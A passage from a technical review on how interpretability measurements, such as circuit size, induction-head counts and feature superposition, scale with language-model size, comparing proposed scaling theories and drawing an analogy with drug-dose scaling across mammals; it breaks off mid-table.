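It also matters whether a circuit is measured in heads or in connections. A researcher who keeps ten heads usually keeps all their outgoing connections, including many that the search for a circuit had rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping these extra connections can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones.

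Using the whole faithfulness curve avoids the need to choose a threshold. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, measures the area under the curve across many circuit sizes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the ablation rule and results at a series of sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The area is still a poor basis for a size law. In Elimadi's comparison, the ordinary model scored better on area (0.87 against 0.60) but needed far more edges for high faithfulness. Fitting an exponent at each of several faithfulness levels and checking whether the exponents agree would be more informative.

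### The same algorithm with more heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) conducted the most direct study of circuits across model sizes, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. Each Pythia model has 154 saved versions from different points in training.

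They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

- completing the Mary-and-John sentence
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence

They found circuits with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much the model's performance would change if a given edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt. They ranked the edges by this estimate and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. EAP-IG is much faster than testing each edge separately, which made it practical for so many models and checkpoints.

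The models generally learned each task after a similar amount of training, whatever their size. For example, the heads that copy the correct name emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. The algorithm for the Mary-and-John task was also stable. In Pythia, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this signal to steer attention away from "John". A third group copies "Mary" to the output or suppresses "John".

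Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the total effect at each of these steps came from heads of the expected type. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in every model from 160 million parameters up. It stayed fairly steady even when individual heads changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model continued to solve the task.

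The number of components grew with model size. The correlation between parameter count and the average number of nodes in the circuit was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for the Mary-and-John and "is/are" tasks, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. In larger models, more heads shared the same role. An explanation of what each type of head does in a small model may therefore carry over to larger ones, even if the number of heads doesn't. But the evidence comes from one model family and simple tasks, and only the Mary-and-John algorithm was checked in detail.

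### From a correlation to an exponent

These correlations are too uncertain to establish a size law because Pythia has only six model sizes in this range. With six points, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.97. Only the year task's correlation is statistically significant.

It is also hard to infer the exponent from a correlation. If circuit size grew exactly in proportion to parameter count, the correlation across these six sizes would be 1. If it grew as the 0.25 power of parameter count, the correlation would still be 0.94, even though a network 1,000 times as large would have a circuit only 5.6 times as large.

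Makou and colleagues published edge counts that allow a rough estimate. They studied five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees a random series of words such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to produce D. They used ACDC, a slower method that removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. They chose a threshold for each model but also reported circuit sizes at neighbouring thresholds, so all five models can be compared at the same one:

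| Parameters | Layers × heads per layer | Edges in the whole network | Circuit, threshold chosen per model | Circuit, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 436 | 590 |
| 160 million | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 1,396 | 1,396 |
| 410 million | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 3,444 | 2,073 |
| 1 billion | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 939 | 1,425 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2,097 | 2,097 |

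Circuit size follows the number of edges in the network more closely than the number of parameters. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters have the same layout of layers and heads, and their circuits are almost the same size at the same threshold. The 1-billion-parameter model has wider layers but fewer heads than the 410-million-parameter model, and its circuit is smaller.

Log-log fits to the last column give an exponent of 0.33 against parameters (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.79) and 0.29 against the number of edges in the network (0.16 to 0.43). The exponent against edges rises to 0.44 with the thresholds chosen for each model. So for this task, circuits grew considerably more slowly than the whole network. The chosen circuits contained 33% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.6% in the largest.

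Part of that fall comes from counting edges rather than components. Because each component can connect to every component in later layers, the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. An exponent of 0.29 against edges therefore becomes about 0.58 against components, and 0.44 becomes about 0.88, which is much closer to isometric growth.

The estimate is also weak because using the same threshold doesn't guarantee the same faithfulness. The smallest model gets only 62% of the copying problems right, compared with at least 95% for the others, and leaving it out lowers the exponent from 0.29 to 0.19. The remaining four models have only two clearly different network sizes, about 10,000 and 80,000 edges, which is too few to test whether the relationship is a power law.

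The search method can also change the exponent. Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG, the method Tigges and colleagues used, needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to recover half of the full model's accuracy, and the gap was largest in the larger models. Some of the growth in circuit size that Tigges and colleagues found may therefore come from EAP-IG becoming less efficient as models grow. Tigges and colleagues also began their search with a range from one edge to 5% of the model's edges. If they never searched beyond that range, the smallest model's circuits could have had at most about 66 edges, based on Makou and colleagues' edge count, and this limit would exaggerate the growth.

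In the copying study, repeated searches often found different edges, but the resulting circuits performed the same task and their sizes usually differed by only a few percent. Circuit size may be easier to reproduce than the exact set of components, provided the threshold and search method stay fixed.

### Counting induction heads

Copying depends on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counted these heads by how strongly they attend to the word after the earlier occurrence, then removed them to confirm that the ability disappeared:

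| Model | Induction heads | All attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3 to 6 | 144 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 11 | 384 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 3 | 128 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 3 | 256 |
| OLMoE, 7 billion, of which 1 billion active | 4 | 256 |

Xu concludes that induction circuits grow more slowly than the number of heads. This looks right across families, but the two Pythia models don't show it, since induction heads make up 2.9% of all heads in one and 2.3% in the other. The count for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model rises from 3 to 6 or 11 when the selection rule is looser, a range as wide as the one across all five models. Removing the 3 most selective heads eliminates 94% of the model's induction ability, and removing all 11 eliminates the rest.

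Xu also reports that a constant share of heads, 17–19%, do identifiable specialized work in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. A constant share would be an isometric law. But Xu classified only the top-ranked 21% of heads in each model, so the share could not have exceeded 21%. A second method gave about 18% in two of the Pythia models, but between 5% and 27% in the three larger models in the table.

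### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh counts the attention heads that must be removed to cut a model's performance by 80%, and argues that circuit size depends more on how attention heads are designed than on the number of parameters.

An attention head works with three sets of numbers. The query describes what the current word position is looking for, the keys describe what each earlier position offers, and the values contain the information to pass on. In standard multi-head attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values:

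output of head i = softmax(Qᵢ Kgᵀ / √d) Vg

Here g is the group that head i belongs to and d is the size of each query. The softmax function turns the matches between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1. Designers made heads in a group share keys and values to save memory when a model generates text. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

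Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were the Mary-and-John sentence, copying by induction heads, and recall of facts such as the capital of France. The table shows the number of removals needed, with the factual results based on facts that all three models in a family knew:

| Model | Mary and John | Copying | Factual recall |
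|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | no measurable ability | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The gap between the families is large, especially for factual recall. On the Mary-and-John task, removing the most important head reduced the largest Qwen model's score by 90% and made the two smaller ones rate the wrong name as more likely. Within each family, the counts show no consistent trend with model size. In Pythia, the direction of the change depends on which facts are tested. From 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, the count rises from 50 to 93 for the shared facts, but falls from 36 to 4 when each model is tested on all the facts it can recall.

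### One bottleneck above a certain size

Venkatesh also found that removing all the attention heads in the first layer lowered factual recall by 36% in the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by 97% and 93% in the two larger Qwen models. The most important head for the Mary-and-John task was in the last layer of the smallest model, but in the first layer of the other two.

Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, in which factual recall collapses to a single bottleneck. The evidence is good for a change of location but weaker for a change in circuit size, because Venkatesh reports eight removals for the smallest model in the text but one in the results table. Three model sizes are also too few to show whether the change is abrupt. Still, a researcher who had studied only the smallest model would have looked for the bottleneck in the wrong layer of the larger ones.

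A large circuit can have a bottleneck. If every later step depends on one head in the first layer, removing that head will ruin the task, however many other heads contribute. The first layer was critical for both factual recall and the Mary-and-John task, so it may do something general that many tasks need. Removing heads from other layers did no comparable damage, which shows that the first layer is special but not that it performs the tasks alone. A faithfulness test, which checks whether the circuit can perform the task by itself, would give a better idea of the circuit's size.

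### Whether the attention design is the cause

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of grouped-query attention from those of other differences between Pythia and Qwen2.5. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, training recipe and tokenizer. The factual tests also used different prompts, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen given a question-and-answer format. With only one family for each design, any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

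The unit of counting may also favour Qwen. Removing a shared set of keys and values disables all the heads that use it, six or seven at once in these models, so one removal in Qwen can equal several in Pythia. This could explain most of the gap on the Mary-and-John task, but not the difference between 1 removal and 50 or more in factual recall.

Absolute counts from different studies are even harder to compare. Xu removed three heads from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and eliminated 94% of its copying ability, whereas Venkatesh had to remove 22 heads from the 1.4-billion-parameter version to cause 80% damage. The two tests used different prompts, measures of damage and ways of choosing heads.

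Venkatesh's results are strong evidence that a size law fitted to one model family may not apply to another. Grouped-query attention is a plausible reason, since sharing keys and values forces information through fewer channels. Researchers would have to train matching models with and without shared keys and values to test this, as Venkatesh suggests.

Model families can differ in how they perform a task as well as in how many heads they use. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models with about 1 billion parameters and finds that different families rely on different types of attention pattern for the Mary-and-John task. The stable algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found may therefore be more a feature of Pythia than of language models in general.

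### Circuits in larger models

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of these methods on a large model. It examined how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, chooses the right letter in a multiple-choice question. 45 nodes (32 attention heads and 13 neuron blocks) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the answer. That is less than 1% of the model's 5,200 heads and blocks.

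The figure covers only the end of the circuit, because it leaves out nodes that act through other nodes. The nodes were also harder to explain than to find. Some heads seemed to pick out the nth item in a list, but this only partly explained their behaviour when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. The smaller Chinchilla models can't be used to calculate an exponent for this circuit. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the largest model did so 68% of the time.

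A small share of a large model's connections can still be a large number. *GKnow* (2026) searches for circuits with at least 80% faithfulness on tasks about gender, in language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It calls these circuits quite small because 10,000 connections, or edges, is under 1% of the total and even 100,000 is under 7%. But 100,000 edges is three times as many as GPT-2 small has altogether. The absolute number matters more than the share for people who have to inspect the connections.

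Circuits built from dictionary features have different scaling problems. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, about a hundred features are active at each word position, so the graph grows with the length of the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the explained behaviour, but tens of thousands of edges can remain. The graphs also leave out part of the mechanism, because they don't explain why attention heads attend to particular positions.

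In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used similar graphs to study five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to continue with "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. The two smallest always chose "a", the more common word.

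In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model had produced "an" or "accountant", and they helped it choose "an". These features were seldom active in the two smallest models. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, many were active when the model succeeded and far fewer when it failed. When Hanna and Ameisen made these features five times as strong in cases where the models had failed, the models became much more likely to choose "an". The circuit therefore seems to develop gradually over this range of sizes, and the number of active features partly reflects whether the model can do the task. A scaling line fitted through all five models would mix the growth of a working circuit with its first appearance.

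## Theories that would explain a size law inside networks

The measured exponents for sparsity and circuit size are uncertain and differ between model families. A fitted line alone gives no reason to expect the same exponent at untested sizes. A mechanism can supply that reason and can also show where the exponent should change. The vascular theory, for example, predicted a change for small mammals, though it got the direction of the change wrong.

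Most of the candidate theories started as explanations of neural scaling laws, in which prediction loss falls as a power law of network size. They rest on different assumptions about what a network gains as it grows, which imply different size laws for the network's parts.

### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. One quantum might be continuing a numbered list, and another might be recalling a particular fact. The theory makes three assumptions:

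- A network either has a quantum or lacks it.
- Networks learn the most useful quanta first, so a larger network has all the quanta of a smaller one and some extra ones.
- The share of predictions that need the kth quantum is proportional to k^−(1+α), where α is a positive constant.

A network that has learned the first n quanta makes avoidable errors only when a prediction needs one of the others. If every missing quantum is equally costly when needed, the excess loss (the part that a large enough network could eliminate) is proportional to the total frequency of the missing quanta:

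excess loss ∝ Σ k^−(1+α), summed over all k > n

This sum is approximately n^−α/α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, a network with N parameters has room for N/C quanta, so

excess loss ∝ N^−α

The number of mechanisms is therefore isometric with parameter count, whatever the value of α, while the size of each mechanism stays constant (an exponent of zero). Loss falls slowly because the newly learned skills are rarely needed. With α = 0.083, a network with ten times as many parameters has ten times as many quanta but only 17% less excess loss. Listing every mechanism in the larger network would take ten times as much work, although the list for the smaller network would still be correct.

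The number of quanta a network learns grows in proportion to its parameters only if there is enough training data. If the network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum and data are the limit, the number of quanta is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), where D is the amount of data. Adding parameters then doesn't increase the number.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. Wider networks solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. Individual subtasks went abruptly from unsolved to solved as networks grew, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the problem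 to have the structure the theory assumes.

The evidence from real language is much weaker. In six Pythia models, the average loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that the frequencies of quanta fall with an exponent of 1.083. To estimate those frequencies, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 words or word pieces that the smallest model predicted confidently. They grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training, assuming that such predictions use the same mechanism. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

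That range allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. It includes both 0.083 and the exponent of about 0.35 that other researchers have found for DeepMind's Chinchilla models after allowing for loss that no network could avoid. Because either value would pass, the test provides little support for the theory.

Most predictions also improved gradually over several model sizes instead of at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions depend on several quanta, but they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

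### Interference that shrinks with width

A network can also make errors because it stores its features too close together. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this with a toy network trained to compress the values of many features into m numbers, where m is the network's width, and then recover them. They could make the network store only some of the features or nearly all of them by changing a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights.

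In weak superposition, the network stores the most common features and drops the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, which is the same sum as in the quantization model. If feature frequencies fall as rank^−(1+α) and the network keeps the m most common features, the loss is proportional to m^−α.

In strong superposition, every feature has a direction, but the directions overlap. When feature j is active, it adds an error to the network's reading of feature i that is proportional to the overlap between their directions, so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap.

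The typical squared overlap follows from geometry. Measured along m perpendicular axes, the squared components of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so their average is 1/m. Directions spread evenly through the space overlap by about this much. No arrangement can do much better, because among ν directions the largest squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

and this approaches 1/m when there are many more directions than dimensions. So

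excess loss ∝ 1/m

Doubling the width halves the excess loss, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of 1. Feature frequencies hardly affect this exponent unless they fall very steeply. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2α, but they did not derive this rule.

They then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated every token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

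The match is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about features inside the network. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the first result shows mainly that the directions are well spread out. Designers choose the vocabulary, so the number of these "features" could not have grown through learning. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent may partly reflect depth.

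If strong superposition holds throughout a network, a larger network represents the same features as a smaller one but reads them more accurately, so the number of features has a scaling exponent of zero.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that this is only true above a critical width. In their toy model, a narrow network represents more features than it has dimensions but leaves others out completely. As the network gets wider, it represents more of them, until at the critical width it represents them all. Above that width, the excess loss falls approximately as 1/m, while far below it, width has little effect. The critical width is roughly proportional to

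E × log(n/E)

where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active at once. With 10,000 features, raising E from 50 to 100 would raise the critical width by a factor of about 1.7.

This would be a regime change, so a researcher who studied only narrow networks would see the feature count rise with width and might extend the line past the point where the rise stops. Rare features are the last to gain a direction, so the critical width is higher when some features are much rarer than others. Language has a very long tail of rare concepts, so even large language models might be below the critical width. Guo and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders could help test their predictions in language models, but they have not tried this.

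### Modules that keep a constant share

Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, treat neurons as a limited resource that a network divides among modules, one for each subtask. They propose that a subtask's loss is inversely proportional to the number of neurons in its module, and that all modules grow by the same factor when the network gets wider.

The constant shares follow if training divides the neurons in the best possible way. Suppose two subtasks have losses of A/n₁ and B/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of neurons in their modules. For a fixed total number of neurons, the combined loss is lowest when

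n₁ / n₂ = √(A/B)

The total doesn't appear in this formula, so the ratio stays the same as the network grows. Module size is then isometric with the number of neurons.

If designers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of width. Song and colleagues assume that the neurons available to a module grow only in proportion to width. Module size therefore grows as N^(1/3), and loss, which is inversely proportional to module size, falls as N^(−1/3). They note that this is close to the Chinchilla exponent but that the match could be a coincidence.

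The experiments were very small. In the main test of constant shares, a network with 1,000 neurons in one hidden layer learned to square two numbers separately. Song and colleagues kept the network the same size and varied how strongly training rewarded accuracy compared with using few neurons, which changed how many of the 1,000 neurons were in use.

When the first number counted three times as much as the second, its module had about 2.35 times as many neurons, and this ratio stayed nearly constant as the total number of neurons in use changed. The formula above predicts a ratio of √3, or about 1.7. The result gives some support to the idea that each module keeps a constant share of the neurons, but the explanation for that share predicts the wrong ratio. No neuron worked on both numbers, so the test did not include superposition, which seems to be common in language models.

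Existing measurements of circuit size don't distinguish between the two theories. The exponent for copying circuits in Pythia is too uncertain to rule out either the zero growth that the quantization model implies or the growth that Song and colleagues expect.

### Layers that repeat the same work

Depth may reduce loss in a different way from width. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted about 200 results from Chinchilla models, using separate exponents for width and depth. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth.

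One explanation for the effect of depth is averaging. If many layers make the same correction with independent errors, the mean squared error of their average is inversely proportional to the number of layers. In Pythia models, most middle layers change the internal state by similar small amounts, and these changes get smaller as models get deeper. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that added layers mostly do new kinds of work. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, a paper from October 2026, points out that averaging doesn't explain why the layers behave alike.

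If averaging is the main effect, deeper networks have more copies of the same steps and few new ones. This fits the finding that in larger Pythia models, more attention heads share each role in the Mary-and-John task while the algorithm stays the same.

### A representation that improves during training

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) looked directly for regular change in an internal representation. The hypothesis is that loss improves predictably because a network's internal structure changes predictably with scale.

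The experiment used sequences of the letters A, B and C, produced by a process that switches between three hidden states. The best way to predict the next letter is to track the probability of each hidden state. These three probabilities add to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, or two-dimensional simplex. A linear probe can recover an approximation of this point from a trained network's activations.

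Farrugia-Roberts varied the number of training steps and kept the network at about 142,000 parameters. Over the first 30 million steps or so, both the excess loss and the probe's error fell roughly as power laws. In the one network trained for 100 million steps, the probe's error then rose and began to level off.

One possible reason is that the network was converging on a representation close to the ideal one but not identical to it. Its distance from the ideal would then shrink regularly at first and later level off. This idea predicted the levelling off before it happened, but a simple version did not fit the measurements closely.

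The study is one of the few to track a known internal structure over a wide range of scale. It gives no exponent for network size. The representation and the predictions improved together, but the study does not show that one caused the other.

### Bits stored per parameter

The best example of an isometric quantity in neural networks is the amount of information they can memorize. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and calculated how many bits the models must have stored to recall the facts as accurately as they did. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences, which contain no patterns that a model could learn instead of memorizing. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels.

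All three found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the amount per parameter differed:

| What the models memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Invented facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Random sequences | about 3.6 |
| Random labels | 0.78 |

Morris and colleagues list the capacities of 16 models with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters. A log-log line through their full-precision results has a slope of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.03). This estimate is far more precise than any exponent for features or circuits.

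Storage limits also give a simple reason to expect an exponent near 1. A parameter stored as 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information, so a network's maximum capacity is isometric, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Real networks seem to use a roughly constant fraction of that capacity.

The coefficient depends on training and data. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but using 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the capacity for useful knowledge fell 20-fold for facts seen 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token limited the drop to about twofold. An estimate for a bigger model trained on web pages could therefore be wrong by a large factor if the coefficient came from small models trained on clean text, even with the right exponent.

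The capacity results give some support to the quantization model's assumption that each piece of knowledge takes up a fixed number of parameters. In the invented biographies, a birth date has 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits, which is equivalent to eight parameters at two bits each. But a skill such as copying a name is not a stored fact, and nobody has shown that it takes a fixed number of parameters. Capacity is also an upper limit, so it can't be used to determine how many facts or features a particular network contains.

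### The same loss from different mechanisms

Several of these theories can produce the same loss curve. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) combines the effects of width and depth. If the excess loss is the sum of one term proportional to 1/width and another proportional to 1/depth, the best design for a given number of parameters, N, keeps width and depth in a constant ratio. Both then grow as N^(1/3), so the excess loss falls as N^(−1/3). The resource model gives the same exponent, and so does the quantization model if α is 1/3.

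A network with 1,000 times as many parameters would then have one-tenth of the excess loss according to all of them, but its interior would look very different:

| Theory | Change inside a network with 1,000 times as many parameters |
|---|---|
| Quantization model | 1,000 times as many skills, each using the same number of parameters |
| Strong superposition and layer averaging | The same features with one-tenth of the average squared overlap, and ten times as many layers doing similar work |
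| Resource model | The same modules, each with ten times as many neurons |

An accurate forecast of loss therefore can't show which size law holds for the parts.

Training matching series of networks on data with different frequency distributions could help to separate the theories. The quantization model predicts a different loss exponent for each distribution, while strong superposition predicts nearly the same exponent unless the frequencies fall very steeply. Liu and Gore argue that in current language models the data mainly affect the coefficients and leave the exponents fixed. Their formula fitted three model families well with the exponents set in advance, but this doesn't rule out other exponents.

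Different theories may also apply at different stages of training. For the amount of data, the exponents predicted from the statistics of language are 0.14 to 0.19, which match early training, while the exponent later in training is closer to 1/3.

A more direct test would look for rare features in small networks. Under the quantization model, a small network has no trace of a skill it hasn't learned. Under strong superposition, the rare features are present, but interference makes them hard to read. Researchers could also measure the same module at several network sizes. It should grow with the network under the resource model but not under the quantization model.

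Larger Pythia models use more heads on tasks that even small ones can do, which suggests growing modules or repeated work. Planning features appear only in larger Qwen-3 models and look more like a new skill, though one learned gradually. Networks may add copies of the mechanisms they already have while also learning rarer skills. If so, the exponent for circuit size would depend on whether researchers chose tasks that their smallest network could already do.

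## Whether the argument from drug scaling to networks holds

Theory doesn't settle which size law applies inside a network, so researchers who want a forecast would have to do what pharmacologists do: measure small systems and extend the line. That argument rests on six premises:

1. Size is one well-defined variable.
2. The measured quantity belongs to the network and not to the measuring tool.
3. Small and large networks share a design, as mammals do.
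4. Researchers can separate the effect of size from that of training, as they can separate a child's weight from its maturity.
5. No regime change lies between the largest network measured and the target.
6. The likely error is small enough for the decision.

The closest published comparison is an essay, *Interpretability through two lenses*. It contrasts a biological approach to networks, based on features and circuits, with a physical one that looks for simple general laws, including scaling laws, but it doesn't mention drugs or body size. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) applies scaling laws in the opposite direction, from networks to animals. The computation needed to train a network grows roughly as the square of its size, so a brain twice as large might need four times as much learning, which may have limited the evolution of larger brains.

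### The record for loss

Forecasts of loss are the best evidence for extrapolating from small networks. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of internal code by extrapolating from models that used at most 1/10,000 of its computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats such predictability as an established fact within any one family of architectures.

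The Delphi forecast is more convincing because Marin, the open research project behind it, registered the prediction before the result was known. The forecast needed 300 times less computation than the run it predicted, according to Marin Community's model page, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. Marin later registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with a different design, and the finished model's loss was lower, according to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. *ArchSpace* (2026) also froze its scaling laws before testing them on larger runs and had an average error of 0.33%.

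Even for loss, the accuracy of a forecast depends on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. Marin's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average, while a standard formula fitted to the smaller runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much.

Loss is also easy to predict because it averages over a huge number of predictions, so irregularities in individual skills tend to cancel out. Performance on particular tasks is much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. Performance on one test of common-sense questions followed a clean law in one study but rose and fell in another, although the two studies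 used some of the same training text.

The circuit for one task is more like a score on a single task than like average loss. Pharmacology has the same difference between averages and individual cases, where the pooled exponent is precise but the exponents for individual drugs vary widely.

### Training settings that carry over

Engineers also reuse some results from small networks directly. Before training, they choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. The best learning rate normally depends on the network's size. In one set of small networks, it shifted about tenfold as width rose from 256 to 8,192.

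*Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives rules for rescaling a network's starting weights and learning rates with width, so that the best base settings stay nearly the same as width changes. Engineers can then tune a small network and copy its settings to a large one. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with settings from a 40-million-parameter model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

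A simple sum shows why this works. If n independent random numbers each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their sum has a typical size of √n. Multiplying the sum by α/√n, where α is a constant, keeps its typical size the same for any n. Reusing the best multiplier for 100 numbers on 10,000 numbers would make the result ten times too large, whereas the best α can be reused for any n. Dedrick and colleagues did something similar for drugs when they replaced ordinary time with equivalent time.

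Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, tuned a model with 50 million parameters and transferred the settings to a run that used about 600 times as much computation. Their explanation is that two networks of different sizes behave alike if both are close to the same infinitely large network. But the benefit carried over only in part, since tuning each type of component separately sped up training 2.3-fold in the small model and 1.32-fold in the large one. The best learning rate also changed with the length of training until the researchers added a further correction.

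Hyperparameter transfer is good evidence that engineers can learn something useful about large networks from small ones. It works because engineers build the small and large networks to behave alike, which pharmacologists can't do with mice and people. Interpretability researchers could study series of networks built this way. Measurements of the networks' internals might then follow a more regular trend with size, although none of these studies tested that.

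### Premise 1: size is one well-defined variable

Body mass is measured the same way in a mouse and a person, but a network's parameter count can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Marin's later model was a mixture-of-experts with 129 billion parameters, of which only 16 billion were active at a time. Suppose the number of features grew as parameter count to the power 0.75. Scaling up from an ordinary network with 1 billion parameters, we would forecast 38 times as many features in Marin's model based on total parameters, but only 8 times as many based on active ones.

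Designers of such models can vary width, depth, the number of experts and the size of each expert, according to *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026). One number can't describe all four. For many leading commercial models, outside researchers don't even have a parameter count, because the companies don't publish it.

Choosing one definition and applying it consistently isn't enough for the argument to hold if that definition treats small and large networks differently, as a well-known disagreement shows. Two studies estimated how the best number of parameters grows with the computation available for training. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, led by Jared Kaplan, put the exponent at 0.73. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put it at 0.50. For a laboratory with 1,000 times as much computation, the first exponent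 implies a model 155 times as large and the second a model 32 times as large.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to what the studies counted. Kaplan's group left out the embedding parameters, which convert each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings make up half of all parameters in a model with 10 million other parameters, but less than 5% in a model with 1 billion others. When they trained five tiny models and counted every parameter, they got an exponent of 0.49. Leaving out the embeddings and the associated computation raised it to 0.74.

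### An exponent that changed with the study design

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found further causes. They began with methods close to Kaplan's and corrected them step by step, using more than 900 training runs. These are their results for one of two datasets:

| Change in method | Exponent | 95% confidence interval | R² |
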